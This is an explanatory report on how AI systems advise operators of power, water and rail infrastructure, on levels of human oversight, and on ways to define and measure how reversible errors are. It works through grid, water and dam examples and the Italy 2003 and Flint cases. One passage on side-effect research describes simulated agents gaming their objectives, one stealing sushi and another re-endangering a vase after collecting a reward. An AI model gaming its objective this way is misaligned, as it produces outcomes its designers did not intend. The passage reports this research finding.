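# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Critical Infrastructure and the Reversibility of Errors

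## How AI advises the people who run infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as energy, water and transport, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Operators, the people in the control rooms of these systems, have long worked with computers that gather measurements and raise alarms. AI systems now also recommend actions, such as which power line to switch, which pump to run or which train goes first. A recommendation takes effect only if a person or another system carries it out. Human oversight means that people watch the AI system, judge its outputs and are able to intervene. Operators have little time, so somebody has to decide how much oversight each recommendation gets. One appealing answer is that people should check most carefully where mistakes can't be undone. Whether this is right depends on what the advice consists of, how it reaches operators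 and how it goes wrong.

### The control room and the layers beneath it

Control room operators keep a network within its physical limits as conditions change. On a power grid, generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the frequency steady (at 50 hertz in Europe). According to Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission company, mismatches usually come from poor forecasts of weather or demand, power stations that change their output at short notice, or unusual flows from abroad. The operator then calls on control energy, which is reserve power held ready for this purpose. Grid operators also watch for overloaded lines and restore supply after faults. Water supply operators keep tank levels and pressures within bounds, and railway dispatchers keep trains apart and, as far as possible, on time.

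Operational technology connects the operator's screen to the machinery. It is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers (switches that can interrupt the current in a power line). Engineers usually draw it as a stack of layers called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and office computers at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, show where AI typically sits in the stack in joint guidance with seven other agencies.

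| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the breakers, pumps and valves themselves | Source of the data on which models learn |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one piece of plant automatically | Compact models that spot anomalies or balance load on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software and the operator's screens | Early warning of failing equipment |
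| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and systems that coordinate a whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for workflow; detection of cyber threats |

Models that predict from sensor data mostly work in the lower layers, closer to the machinery. Language models mostly work in the upper layers, often on data the utility has copied from its operational network. Distance from the machinery matters for oversight because a wrong answer on a business network has to get past several people or systems before it affects equipment, while a model inside a local controller may act on a pump directly. The division between layers is shifting. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, so a utility may acquire it with a routine replacement part.

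### One recommendation, from sensor to breaker

To see how advice comes about, suppose 1,000 megawatts (MW) must travel from wind farms in the north to a city in the south. One route is a direct line. The other goes through a substation, with two parallel circuits, A and B, running from the north to the substation and a single southern line running from there to the city. Each line and each circuit can safely carry 550 MW.

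Instruments on every line measure current and voltage, and contacts on every breaker show whether it is open or closed. The SCADA system collects these readings every few seconds. Software fits them to a model of the network, discards readings that cannot be right, and produces one consistent estimate of the power flows, such as 400 MW on the direct line and 600 MW on the southern line, which is 50 MW over the southern line's limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags. If the overload lasts, automatic protection disconnects the line, and its power shifts to the remaining lines.

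Power divides among parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current. If the direct line has a reactance of 3 units, circuits A and B have 2 units each (1 unit as a pair) and the southern line has 1 unit, the route through the substation has a reactance of 1 + 1 = 2 units. That route therefore carries (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of the power.

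Next, a model trained on past weather and demand forecasts that the wind will stay strong until evening, so the overload will not pass by itself. An optimiser then searches for remedies. One is redispatch, which means lowering northern generation by 83 MW and raising generation near the city by the same amount. This brings the southern line down to its limit (0.6 × 917 = 550 MW), but the utility has to pay the power stations for the change. Another remedy is to open circuit A. The route through the substation then has a reactance of 3, equal to that of the direct line, so each carries 500 MW and no generator has to change its output.

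*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) explains that this kind of switching is cheap because it uses remotely controllable breakers that the grid already has and that can often survive tens of thousands of operations. Switching also changes flows across the whole network, whereas adjusting a generator has a more local effect. This makes switching powerful but hard to judge by eye. Each switchable line can be in or out, so fifty lines allow 2⁵⁰ configurations, more than a quadrillion, which is too many to try by hand.

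The operator's screen now shows the options in order, with predicted flows and costs. Opening circuit A is the cheapest. But if circuit B then fails, all 1,000 MW falls on the direct line, nearly twice what it can carry, and the predicted flows alone do not show this risk. With both circuits in service, losing B would leave flows of 500 and 500 MW. The operator may know that a thunderstorm is approaching B, or that a crew is working beside it, and may prefer to pay for redispatch. Rejecting or replacing a recommendation in this way is an override.

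In most control rooms, AI still plays a smaller part than this. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report that engineers facing a congested line rely on expertise, live and forecast data, and simulations they set up themselves, and have little automated help in finding a remedy. Once the operator decides, a command passes quickly from the SCADA system through a local controller to the breaker, which opens in about a tenth of a second. The next readings show whether 600 MW has fallen to 500 MW.

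On railways, the readings are train positions, the forecast is a set of arrival times, and the options concern which late train should go first through a junction. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System offers dispatchers these kinds of routing options, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues also mention an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway. In water supply, the readings are tank levels, the forecast is the next day's demand, and the result is a pumping schedule, which usually favours the hours when electricity is cheap. The time available for checking varies widely between sectors, and even within one. Tools that distribute flights among air traffic controllers can make proposals up to seven days ahead, while a controller who has to separate two aircraft has minutes at most.

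### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation that engineers still use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) adopted it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person works without help. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it proposes one. At level 5 it carries out its proposal if the person agrees, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 it does so only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

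For infrastructure, four arrangements cover most of the ladder.

| The operator's part | Rungs | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among options | 2–3 | No action follows |
| Approves one proposal | 4–5 | No action follows |
| Can veto within a time limit | 6 | The action goes ahead |
| Supervises | 7–9 | The action has already happened |

The largest step on the ladder is from the fifth rung to the sixth, where an unanswered recommendation takes effect instead of lapsing. Up to the fifth rung, the operator carries out prior review, checking the recommendation before it takes effect. From the seventh upwards, the operator does monitoring after the fact, watching the effects of the action and correcting errors. A time-limited veto counts as prior review only if the operator looks at the proposal before the time limit, which is far from certain on a busy shift. Inaction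 is not always safe either, since in the grid example the southern line stays overloaded if a proposal that needs approval goes unanswered.

Choosing and approving put different demands on the operator, although they look alike in the last column. An operator who has to pick among three options must compare them, but one who sees a single proposal can simply agree. This allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

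A single ladder of automation hides the fact that a system can automate some functions more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the grid example, the computer does nearly all the gathering and analysing, while the operator selects the action. But the same software has calculated the consequences of each option, so a mistake in the analysis makes every option on the screen wrong. Unless the operator has an independent source of information, human choice is a weaker safeguard than the level of automation suggests.

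More recent writing describes human oversight in terms of loops. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) place a human "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed without approval, which they recommend for restoring service after a failure. A human is "on the loop" when the system runs by itself under a supervisor who can take over, as in predictive maintenance. They leave people out of the loop for balancing that has to happen within milliseconds. A human "in command" sets the goals and the safety limits that no recommendation may cross, and makes the strategic decisions in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one infrastructure system to use several of these modes at once and to move between them. A description such as "the grid has human oversight" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the function and the action.

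### Optimisers, learned models and language-model agents

AI can mean several kinds of software, which reviewers have to check in different ways. An optimiser works from a model that engineers have written down, an objective such as lowest cost, and constraints such as "no line above 550 MW". It normally returns the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone with the network model can test that answer against the constraints. Railway traffic management still relies heavily on optimisation.

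A learned model takes its rules from data. Most forecasts of demand, wind and equipment failure come from such models. With reinforcement learning, a program can learn to choose actions by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good outcomes. It may produce answers much faster than an optimiser, but its training does not guarantee that any given answer respects a power line's limit, so the answers need a separate check. In practice, systems combine these types, as in the grid example, where a learned forecast fed a conventional optimiser.

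Language models generate text, and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This makes it harder to repeat a decision later. A language-model agent also uses other software. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a vendor's case published by the European electricity industry's association, describes an agent layer that runs the analysis tools of a distribution control room and briefs the operator on the results. The agent may run a correct study of the wrong situation, or its briefing may misstate a sound calculation, so the reviewer has to check the choice of study and the briefing as well as the calculation.

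Utilities have been wary of language models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90 percent of the Texas load, listed their weaknesses for grid work: little training data from power engineering, missing safety guardrails, poor adaptation to physical principles and limits on how much text they can take in at once. The models have improved a great deal since August 2025, but some of the difficulty lies outside them. Even a very capable model cannot tell that a breaker's reported position is false unless other data it receives contradicts it.

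### How a recommendation goes wrong

Bad data is the most common cause of wrong recommendations. Suppose tomorrow's plan uses an outage schedule that omits maintenance on circuit B. The optimiser, working correctly, recommends opening circuit A. With B already out of service, that would cut the substation route completely and put 1,000 MW on the direct line. In practice, ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous data entering its dispatch program, and some issues could stay hidden for more than six months. That program is a conventional optimiser, and the errors affected prices rather than equipment, but a learned model would have received the same faulty data. ERCOT also describes much of its accumulated data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

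A model can be out of date even when its data are correct. When a learned model loses accuracy because the plant or its surroundings no longer match the training data, engineers call it drift. A hand-written network model can become outdated in the same way. For example, the direct line might owe its low reactance of 3 to a device that went out of service last week, so that the true figure is now 4.5. Opening circuit A would then leave 600 MW on the southern line instead of the predicted 500, and circuit B would also carry 600 MW, so two lines would exceed their limit, up from one before the switch. An attentive operator might notice the error before opening the circuit, because the southern line already carries 692 MW rather than the 600 MW the model calculates.

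If the software has the wrong objective, its advice can be bad even though every number on the screen is correct. Software that ranks remedies for a grid problem by cost alone will always put the cheapest first, such as opening one circuit, even if that leaves the grid exposed to the failure of another. Likewise, a pumping schedule that minimises the electricity bill may let the tanks run low by morning, leaving little water in reserve if a main bursts. The operator has to notice what the ranking leaves out, which takes knowledge of the network more than skill with the software.

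AI systems may also face situations outside their training data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that these systems handle uncertainty that past statistics can represent, but infrastructure crises often bring cascading failures that those statistics do not contain. In new conditions, a system may fail to act, act inappropriately, or repeat a response that suited an earlier case. Because nearly everything else depends on electricity and telecommunications, a failure in either can spread far beyond its origin. On their account, AI advice is least reliable during crises, when operators are stressed, short of time, and most want it. Their argument draws on crisis research and does not measure how often a particular grid model fails.

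Language models can also invent facts. When an operator asks about an alarm, a model may cite a switching procedure that does not exist, or give a plausible rating for a transformer that nobody has measured. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also recommend that staff practise checking AI output of all kinds against independent evidence, such as separate temperature, vibration or voltage readings. These readings work well for catching errors caused by bad data and outdated models. However, the operator needs the original document to catch an invented procedure, and another sensor does not help when the system has a bad objective.

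### What utilities use now, and what they are still testing

Forecasting is the established use of AI in infrastructure. ERCOT runs machine-learning models that predict how much energy the batteries on its grid hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. One version averages the results of seven models, and an additional neural network covers some extreme weather. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that an in-house AI system helps Swissgrid optimise its use of control energy. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) gives savings figures supplied by two American power companies: $20 million from better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. These figures measure cost, not safety.

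Much of the rest does office work and does not control equipment. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has deployed a tool called HyperQ to check applications from new power stations and flag missing evidence. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's strategy chief, rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". California ISO, the state's grid company, has tried language models on requests for planned maintenance, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The supplier spent months in sessions with more than 200 staff before adapting its models to the company's outage records and procedures. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes a participant as saying that the tool does not really make predictions. Maintenance requests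 still affect safety, as the missing entry for circuit B showed.

Advice on live operations is at an earlier stage. A few tools for congested lines have reached working control rooms, including GridOptions at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, but *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes their role as purely assisting, with information flowing only from machine to operator. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on assistants for grids, railways and air traffic, was still testing its code in February 2026 and planned to combine the components in April on a virtual machine at RTE, the French transmission company. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes AINETUS, an assistant that detects and manages congestion, as moving from simulation towards real conditions. The American research institute EPRI (2026) has opened for testing a language-model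 tool that sorts control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. Larson's (2026) *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time.

Part of the delay is technical. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found that programs for optimising the layout of a grid can handle overheating lines with a simplified calculation, the same approximation as in the example above. The full calculation, which also covers voltage, remained too slow for same-day or day-ahead use, and the programs' interfaces were poorly suited to a control room. Another part of the delay comes from distrust of the outputs. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results and results nobody can audit hold back wider use.

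Regulators have only begun to find out which AI systems are in use. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to require the state's utilities to report twice a year on where they use AI and whether it is classical machine learning or generative AI, with the first reports due in 60 days. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the measure as one of the first of its kind in the country. The regulators already knew of uses including inspections, outage management and customer service, and their concerns included privacy and fabricated output.

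## What it means for an error to be reversible

A control room needs to know what undoing a mistake involves before it can follow a rule to check most carefully where mistakes can't be undone. An operator can reopen a valve in seconds, but the closure may still leave people ill for years. Laws and official guidance use the word "reversible" in their own ways, and the argument for matching review to reversibility depends heavily on the definition.

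A workable definition for infrastructure is that an error is reversible if operators can detect and undo it within the recovery window, at a bearable cost. The recovery window is the time between an action and the point after which nobody can prevent lasting harm. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what operators have to undo, how fast, and at whose expense.

### The command, the state and the consequences

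Suppose an operator shuts the wrong valve on a water main. The command changes the valve's setting, and then the state of the system changes as pressure drops in the streets beyond the valve. The drop in pressure can then have consequences for people's health. Leaky pipes normally let water out, but at low pressure they can draw in dirty groundwater, and some of the people who drink it may fall ill.

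Reopening the valve reverses the command at once and restores the pressure within minutes, but it also pushes any contaminated water into more homes. Utilities therefore often respond to a loss of pressure by telling people to boil their water, flushing the pipes and taking samples. The usual bacterial tests take about a day, so the error looks fully undone on the operator's screen long before anyone knows whether the water is contaminated.

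*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a survey of 63 public documents about AI agents, notes that a snapshot can restore files without retracting a notification or reversing changes in a downstream system. Only two of the documents clearly described a way to repair an agent's outside effects. The survey did not count automatic retries, since repeating a task does not repair damage from the first attempt. The figure reflects what developers write down and may understate what their systems can do. One person did most of the classifying, and the sample favoured detailed documents.

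Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the action can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They wrote these conditions for AI agents that edit files, databases and web pages. Infrastructure seldom meets the third condition, because the outsiders are customers, whose water and power supplies change immediately. It fails the second wherever a network crosses a company's border.

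Undoing an action can also destroy later changes. In one experiment, a program edited a file, another writer then added to it, and restoring the saved original erased the addition. A procedure that merged the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but had to defer when they overlapped. On a grid, by the time an operator wants circuit A back, a neighbouring control room may have taken out one of its own lines, relying on the new flows. Restoring A is then a new switching action that needs its own study.

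Even when the conditions are written down, people classify actions differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools using AI suggestions, his ratings matched the project's draft on 75. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change. Although the review was not an independent check, a utility sorting its switching actions into reversible and irreversible should expect the same disputes.

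### Stopping, undoing, repairing and compensating

Stopping keeps an action from going further. Undoing returns the system to its earlier state, or to one that works equally well. Repair fixes what the error broke, such as a burst main or a burned-out transformer. A large replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Compensation offsets the loss without removing it, with bottled water, a replacement bus or money.

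Stopping partway through a sequence of actions can leave a system in its worst position, even though stopping does nothing new. Suppose that, in the earlier grid example, a crew needs circuit A out of service, and an identical spare circuit, C, can replace it. A and C share a connection at the substation, so the operator has to open A before closing C. Two circuits serve the substation before and after the change, but only B serves it in between. If somebody halts the sequence after the first step, the grid stays in the one configuration where losing B would overload the direct line. From there, a single switching action could either complete the change or reverse it. An emergency stop for such a sequence has to halt it at a safe point that engineers have identified beforehand.

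*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, traces its categories to the database "saga" that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps, each with a prepared compensating step in case a later one fails. Power grid switching plans can work the same way if engineers write down how to reverse each step. The analogy fails on timing, because *Revisable by Design* treats elapsed time as irrelevant to whether to roll back. An overloaded line gets hotter by the minute, so a compensating step that would have worked at first may come too late.

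*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for AI agents that previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for. This is meant to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". The scheme classes physical effects that nobody can restore as irreversible, along with deleted archives and completed payments. A control room screen with an undo button needs the same kind of preview, showing whether undo would restore the pressure and flow as well as the valve position.

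### Whether there is enough time

The time condition in the definition is a simple inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to undo < recovery window

The window must run until even an instant remedy would come too late, to avoid counting the undo time twice. Suppose a faulty schedule has switched off the pumps that fill a tank. The tank holds 600 cubic metres above its safe minimum and loses 20 a minute, so the window is 30 minutes. If the pumps take 20 minutes to restart, the operator has less than 10 minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do.

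In its 2007 guidance on actions that operators take by hand after a fire, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares the time available with the time the action requires. It expects a margin for differences between crews, including how people react to smoke, breathing apparatus and time pressure. Operators also need instruments that help them choose the right action and then show whether it has worked. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the timeline in much the same way, into the wait for a cue, the diagnosis and the hands-on work.

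Average times can make an error look safer than it is. Suppose operators take on average 4 minutes to detect an error, 3 to decide what to do and 5 to undo it, in a window of 15 minutes. The average total is 12 minutes, which leaves 3 to spare, but if the three times vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 3 minutes, the total exceeds 15 minutes in about 23 percent of cases. Reducing that to 1 percent with the same spread would require cutting the average total to about 5.4 minutes. The NRC has funded work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on how to estimate the probability that operators will need more time than they have before something bad happens.

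Detection time is often the hardest of the three times to estimate. If a bad recommendation was based on a false breaker position or an outdated network model, the operator's screen may show the same false information afterwards. The first sign of the error may then be the harm itself, when the operator has no time left to reverse it.

### What undoing costs, and who pays

Most remedies cost something, and some cost more than the error. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget k if, whatever its outcome, there is a way back to the starting state that costs no more than k. The paper's optimistic measure of this cost finds the lowest-cost successful way back from each possible outcome and takes the largest of these figures. Its pessimistic measure takes the highest cost that a recovery plan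 could incur.

Their example is a shopping agent trying to reverse an order. Every step costs 1, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. The lowest-cost way back from a shipped order is to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the basket, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. But the item may sell out before it reaches the basket, and the agent may have to repeat the search any number of times, so the optimistic cost is 12 and the pessimistic cost has no upper limit.

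In planning theory, this recovery would still count as guaranteed. The guarantee depends on a "fairness" assumption, that an action repeated indefinitely eventually produces each of its possible outcomes. Control rooms can't rely on this assumption. An attempt to reconnect a line may fail because a tree is touching the conductor, and repeated attempts will also fail while the tree is still there.

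Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible way to undo 900. For 383 of these, they could also limit the worst-case cost. For another 506, the plan they found guaranteed recovery but set no limit on its cost. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem domain, so the proportion would not carry over to infrastructure. The method left 813 actions unclassified, which suggests that determining whether an action is reversible is hard even in small artificial worlds.

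A single budget does not show who bears each loss, so a claim that a loss is bearable is incomplete unless it specifies who bears it. In the grid example, suppose the operator reverses a bad switching decision by shifting 83 MW of generation for four hours, at an extra cost of €60 per megawatt-hour. The utility is certain to pay the resulting bill of about €20,000. If the operator waits instead and a line fails, households and hospitals bear most of the harm. A utility that considers only its own accounts may find the remedy too expensive and the risk bearable, but the people who would be harmed might disagree.

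### Three ways to put reversibility into mathematics

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action as the probability of getting back to the state it started from within K steps:

φ(s, a, K) = sup over π of P(state s recurs within K steps | action a in state s, then policy π)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing all later actions. The "sup" stands for the highest probability any policy can achieve. With unlimited steps, an action is fully reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0.

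Suppose that one in five openings of circuit A shifts the flows so far that a protective device permanently blocks reconnection. After the other openings, each attempt to reconnect succeeds with probability 0.9. Then φ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 within one attempt and 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, within two, and further attempts cannot raise it above 0.8.

Nobody can calculate φ exactly for a large system, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it by training a neural network to tell which of two moments from recorded runs came first. If one situation always comes before another, the system probably cannot return from the second to the first. The researchers prove that the quantity the network learns is at least half the true probability of return under the policy that produced the runs. A very low value is therefore a reliable warning that return is unlikely under that policy, but a high value does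 not show that an action is reversible.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that this network may pick up the habits of whoever generated the data. If a cautious operator never goes back to a configuration, the network may learn to treat going back as impossible. They also criticise its fixed time window and its single threshold for every situation. Their own method counts how often the program returns to a state within K steps, and adds a rollback that restores the previous state if a move turns out badly. In a simple cliff-walking game, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, which a simulator can provide by resetting the state. A power grid has no such reset, so the result is weak evidence about operational technology.

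φ is hard to apply in a control room for two reasons. It requires the same state to recur, but demand on a grid changes every second, so engineers have to decide which differences to ignore. If their description of the state omits some damage, that damage will count as undone. The formula also assumes the best possible policy, but a utility needs to know what its own operators would manage on an ordinary night. Grinsztajn and colleagues define a version for a fixed policy, which comes close to a probabilistic form of the time test when K is set to the length of the recovery window.

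A probability of return does not measure how much an error destroys. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make this point with vases: if returning to the starting state is all that counts, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. They start from how easily a system can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

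N is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the average, and γ is a discount, a number up to 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. They then compare the current state c with a baseline b, across all the states s that the system might be in:

loss = (1 / number of states) × sum over s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

If γ = 1 and a network has ten possible configurations, all reachable at first, an error that makes one of them permanently unreachable scores 0.1. An error that makes eight permanently unreachable scores 0.8.

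The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their simulated agent snatched sushi from a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase took the reward and then put the vase back in danger. They settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and following both futures forward to catch delayed effects, which removed both faults in their small test worlds. On a grid, however, doing nothing can be the error, and a program that did nothing while the overloaded southern line failed would score a loss of zero.

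Relative reachability also counts every state equally, so losing a configuration that nobody wants weighs as much as losing the one in which the city has clean water. Its discount also changes gradually with time, but a recovery window ends abruptly. With γ = 0.9 per minute, a state 14 minutes away counts for 0.23 and one 16 minutes away for 0.19. These values are close, but if a line overheats after 15 minutes, only the first state can be reached in time to avoid a blackout.

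Control theory avoids some of these problems by dropping the requirement to go back. If L is the set of all states within the safe limits, the viability kernel is:

V = {x in L : some sequence of control actions keeps the system in L for all future time}

The tank from the earlier example shows why V can be smaller than L. The pumps take 20 minutes to restart, and the tank loses 20 × 20 = 400 cubic metres in that time. If the pumps are off when the tank is 350 cubic metres above the minimum, every reading is still within limits, but the level will fall below the minimum whatever the operator does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) warns of such states, which obey the limits now but inevitably violate them later. The tank leaves the kernel after 10 minutes, which is also the latest moment to start the remedy.

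Demolishing an old pumping station is irreversible, but a utility can do it and remain safely inside the kernel. For an operator, knowing whether the system is still inside the kernel is often more useful than knowing whether an action can be undone. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that outside the kernel, failure follows within a finite time. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which applies the idea to shared natural resources, adds that one then has to study how to recover or else redefine the problem. The kernel itself does not show how long recovery would take.

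The kernel is also hard to compute for complicated systems. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a study of how to keep a rotating body within limits, requires safety under every permitted disturbance and uses a smaller region that its method can compute. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the definition to require only a high probability of avoiding failure over a limited period. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) surveys safety filters, which use such regions to keep a controller's actions within the limits. All of these methods depend on a correct list of limits and do not protect against harms left off it.

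### Italy, 2003: a line that would not reconnect

In the early hours of 28 September 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland, according to the computer scientist Chris Johnson. AI played no part in it. The blackout began when a heavily loaded Swiss line, the Lukmanier, sagged close enough to a tree for current to jump across, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee* (2004) by UCTE, the association of European grid companies.

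| Time | Minutes since the first failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:01 | 0 | The Lukmanier line disconnects, and automatic attempts to reconnect it fail |
| 03:08 | 7 | A manual attempt also fails |
| 03:11 | 10 | Swiss coordinators telephone Rome and ask Italy to import 300 MW less |
| 03:16 | 15 | A second line, the San Bernardino, reaches the end of its allowable overload |
| 03:21 | 20 | The import reduction is in effect |
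| 03:25 | 24 | The San Bernardino line touches a tree and disconnects |

About 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of the European grid, and its own grid collapsed within another two and a half minutes.

Reconnecting the line was the obvious way to undo the first failure, but a phase angle of 42 degrees prevented it. Grid voltage rises and falls in a steady cycle, and the phase angle measures how far apart two points on the grid are in that cycle. Closing a breaker across a large angle causes a sudden power surge that can damage nearby generators, so a protective device keeps the breaker from closing.

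The earlier grid example shows how such an angle grows. In the simplified calculation, the angle between two points is proportional to the power flowing between them times the reactance of the route. With circuits A and B both in service, the product for the north and the substation is 600 × 1 = 600. Opening A raises it to 500 × 2 = 1,000. If B then fails, nothing flows through the substation, so its angle matches the city's, and the product rises to 1,000 × 3 = 3,000, five times the original. An operator who opened A expecting to be able to close it again would find it hardest to close after B failed, when it was most needed. After the blackout, the Swiss coordinators added phase angles to their routine calculations of what would happen if a line failed.

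With reconnection blocked, the operators had to relieve the second line within about 15 minutes. They knew of the failure at once but not of the time limit. Ten minutes passed before the telephone call and ten more before Italy had reduced its imports, which was about five minutes too late. The reduction was also too small. An account by the Swiss federal energy office (SFOE) blames the Italian operator for reacting too slowly. UCTE also faults the Swiss side for a lack of urgency and for asking for the wrong remedy. Italy's pumped-storage plants were using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill, and the appropriate response was to shut down the pumps near the border.

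Whether the first failure was reversible therefore depends on whose abilities count. The best possible policy would have saved the grid, because a sufficient remedy was available, but the single Swiss operator on shift did not have the time limit to hand and did not find that remedy. The operator's abilities are the relevant ones when deciding how much to rely on recovery.

Restoring the grid took more than 3,600 switching actions. Power returned to nearly all of northern Italy before 08:00 and to the whole of Sicily by 21:40. The system's state was thus reversible within a day, but customers never received 177 gigawatt-hours of electricity that they would have used.

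### Flint: the water source went back, the lead did not

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River, mainly to save money. The decision did not involve AI. Detroit's water had contained phosphate, which maintains a protective mineral layer inside pipes. Flint added none, so the more corrosive river water wore the layer away, and lead from old pipes and fittings got into the drinking water.

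In October 2015 the city switched back to Detroit's water, which took about a week once officials had agreed to it. This fully reversed the command, but the state of the system took longer to recover because the protective layer had to form again, and lead levels met the federal limit only in the second half of 2016. The harm to children who had drunk the water could not be undone, because lead can stay in bones for decades and no treatment reliably repairs the damage it does to a developing brain. At least 12 people also died of Legionnaires' disease in an outbreak that researchers have linked to the change of water.

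Deciding took up most of the time. Residents complained about the colour and smell within weeks, and in October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. Officials had warning signs for about a year before they acted. A time test based on the assumption that operators would respond to the first credible sign would have greatly underestimated the delay.

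Flint also had no single recovery window. The pipes might have kept most of their protection if the city had added phosphate in the first weeks, but each child's exposure became permanent as it happened. φ for this decision is close to 1 if the state is described only by the water source, but close to 0 if it includes the lead in people's bones. The city later replaced roughly 11,000 lead pipes, which took until 2025, and residents won a settlement of more than $600 million, but neither undid the exposure. The savings had gone to the city's budget, while the residents, who had little say in the decision, bore most of the harm.

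### A dam release and a wrong train order

A dam operator, with no AI involved, might open the wrong gate and send an extra 150 cubic metres of water a second down the river. If the operator closes the gate after six minutes, 54,000 cubic metres will have escaped. With 10 cubic metres a second flowing into the reservoir, the level will recover in an hour and a half if the operator holds all of it back. But the operator cannot use the gate to stop the surge already moving downstream, which travels at 2 metres a second and reaches a campsite 3 kilometres away in 25 minutes.

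The people at the campsite still have a recovery window, but only if somebody warns them. The length of a window therefore depends on the remedy as well as the error. Closing the gate can limit the surge only from the moment it takes effect, while a siren may still save everyone 20 minutes later. A utility that tests only its ability to close the gate has tested the wrong remedy. Keeping the gate shut can also be risky in a flood, because every hour without a release uses up storage that the operator may need later.

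A wrong train order is the opposite case, an error that is impractical to undo but hardly matters. Suppose a dispatcher, again without AI, sends a freight train ahead of an express onto 20 kilometres of track where no train can overtake. At 80 kilometres an hour, the freight train takes 15 minutes. The express could have covered the distance in seven and a half, but it has to follow at a safe distance and arrives about ten minutes late. Backing the freight train up to the junction would take longer than that and block the line for other trains. The signalling system keeps the trains apart in either order, so the railway stays within its safe limits.

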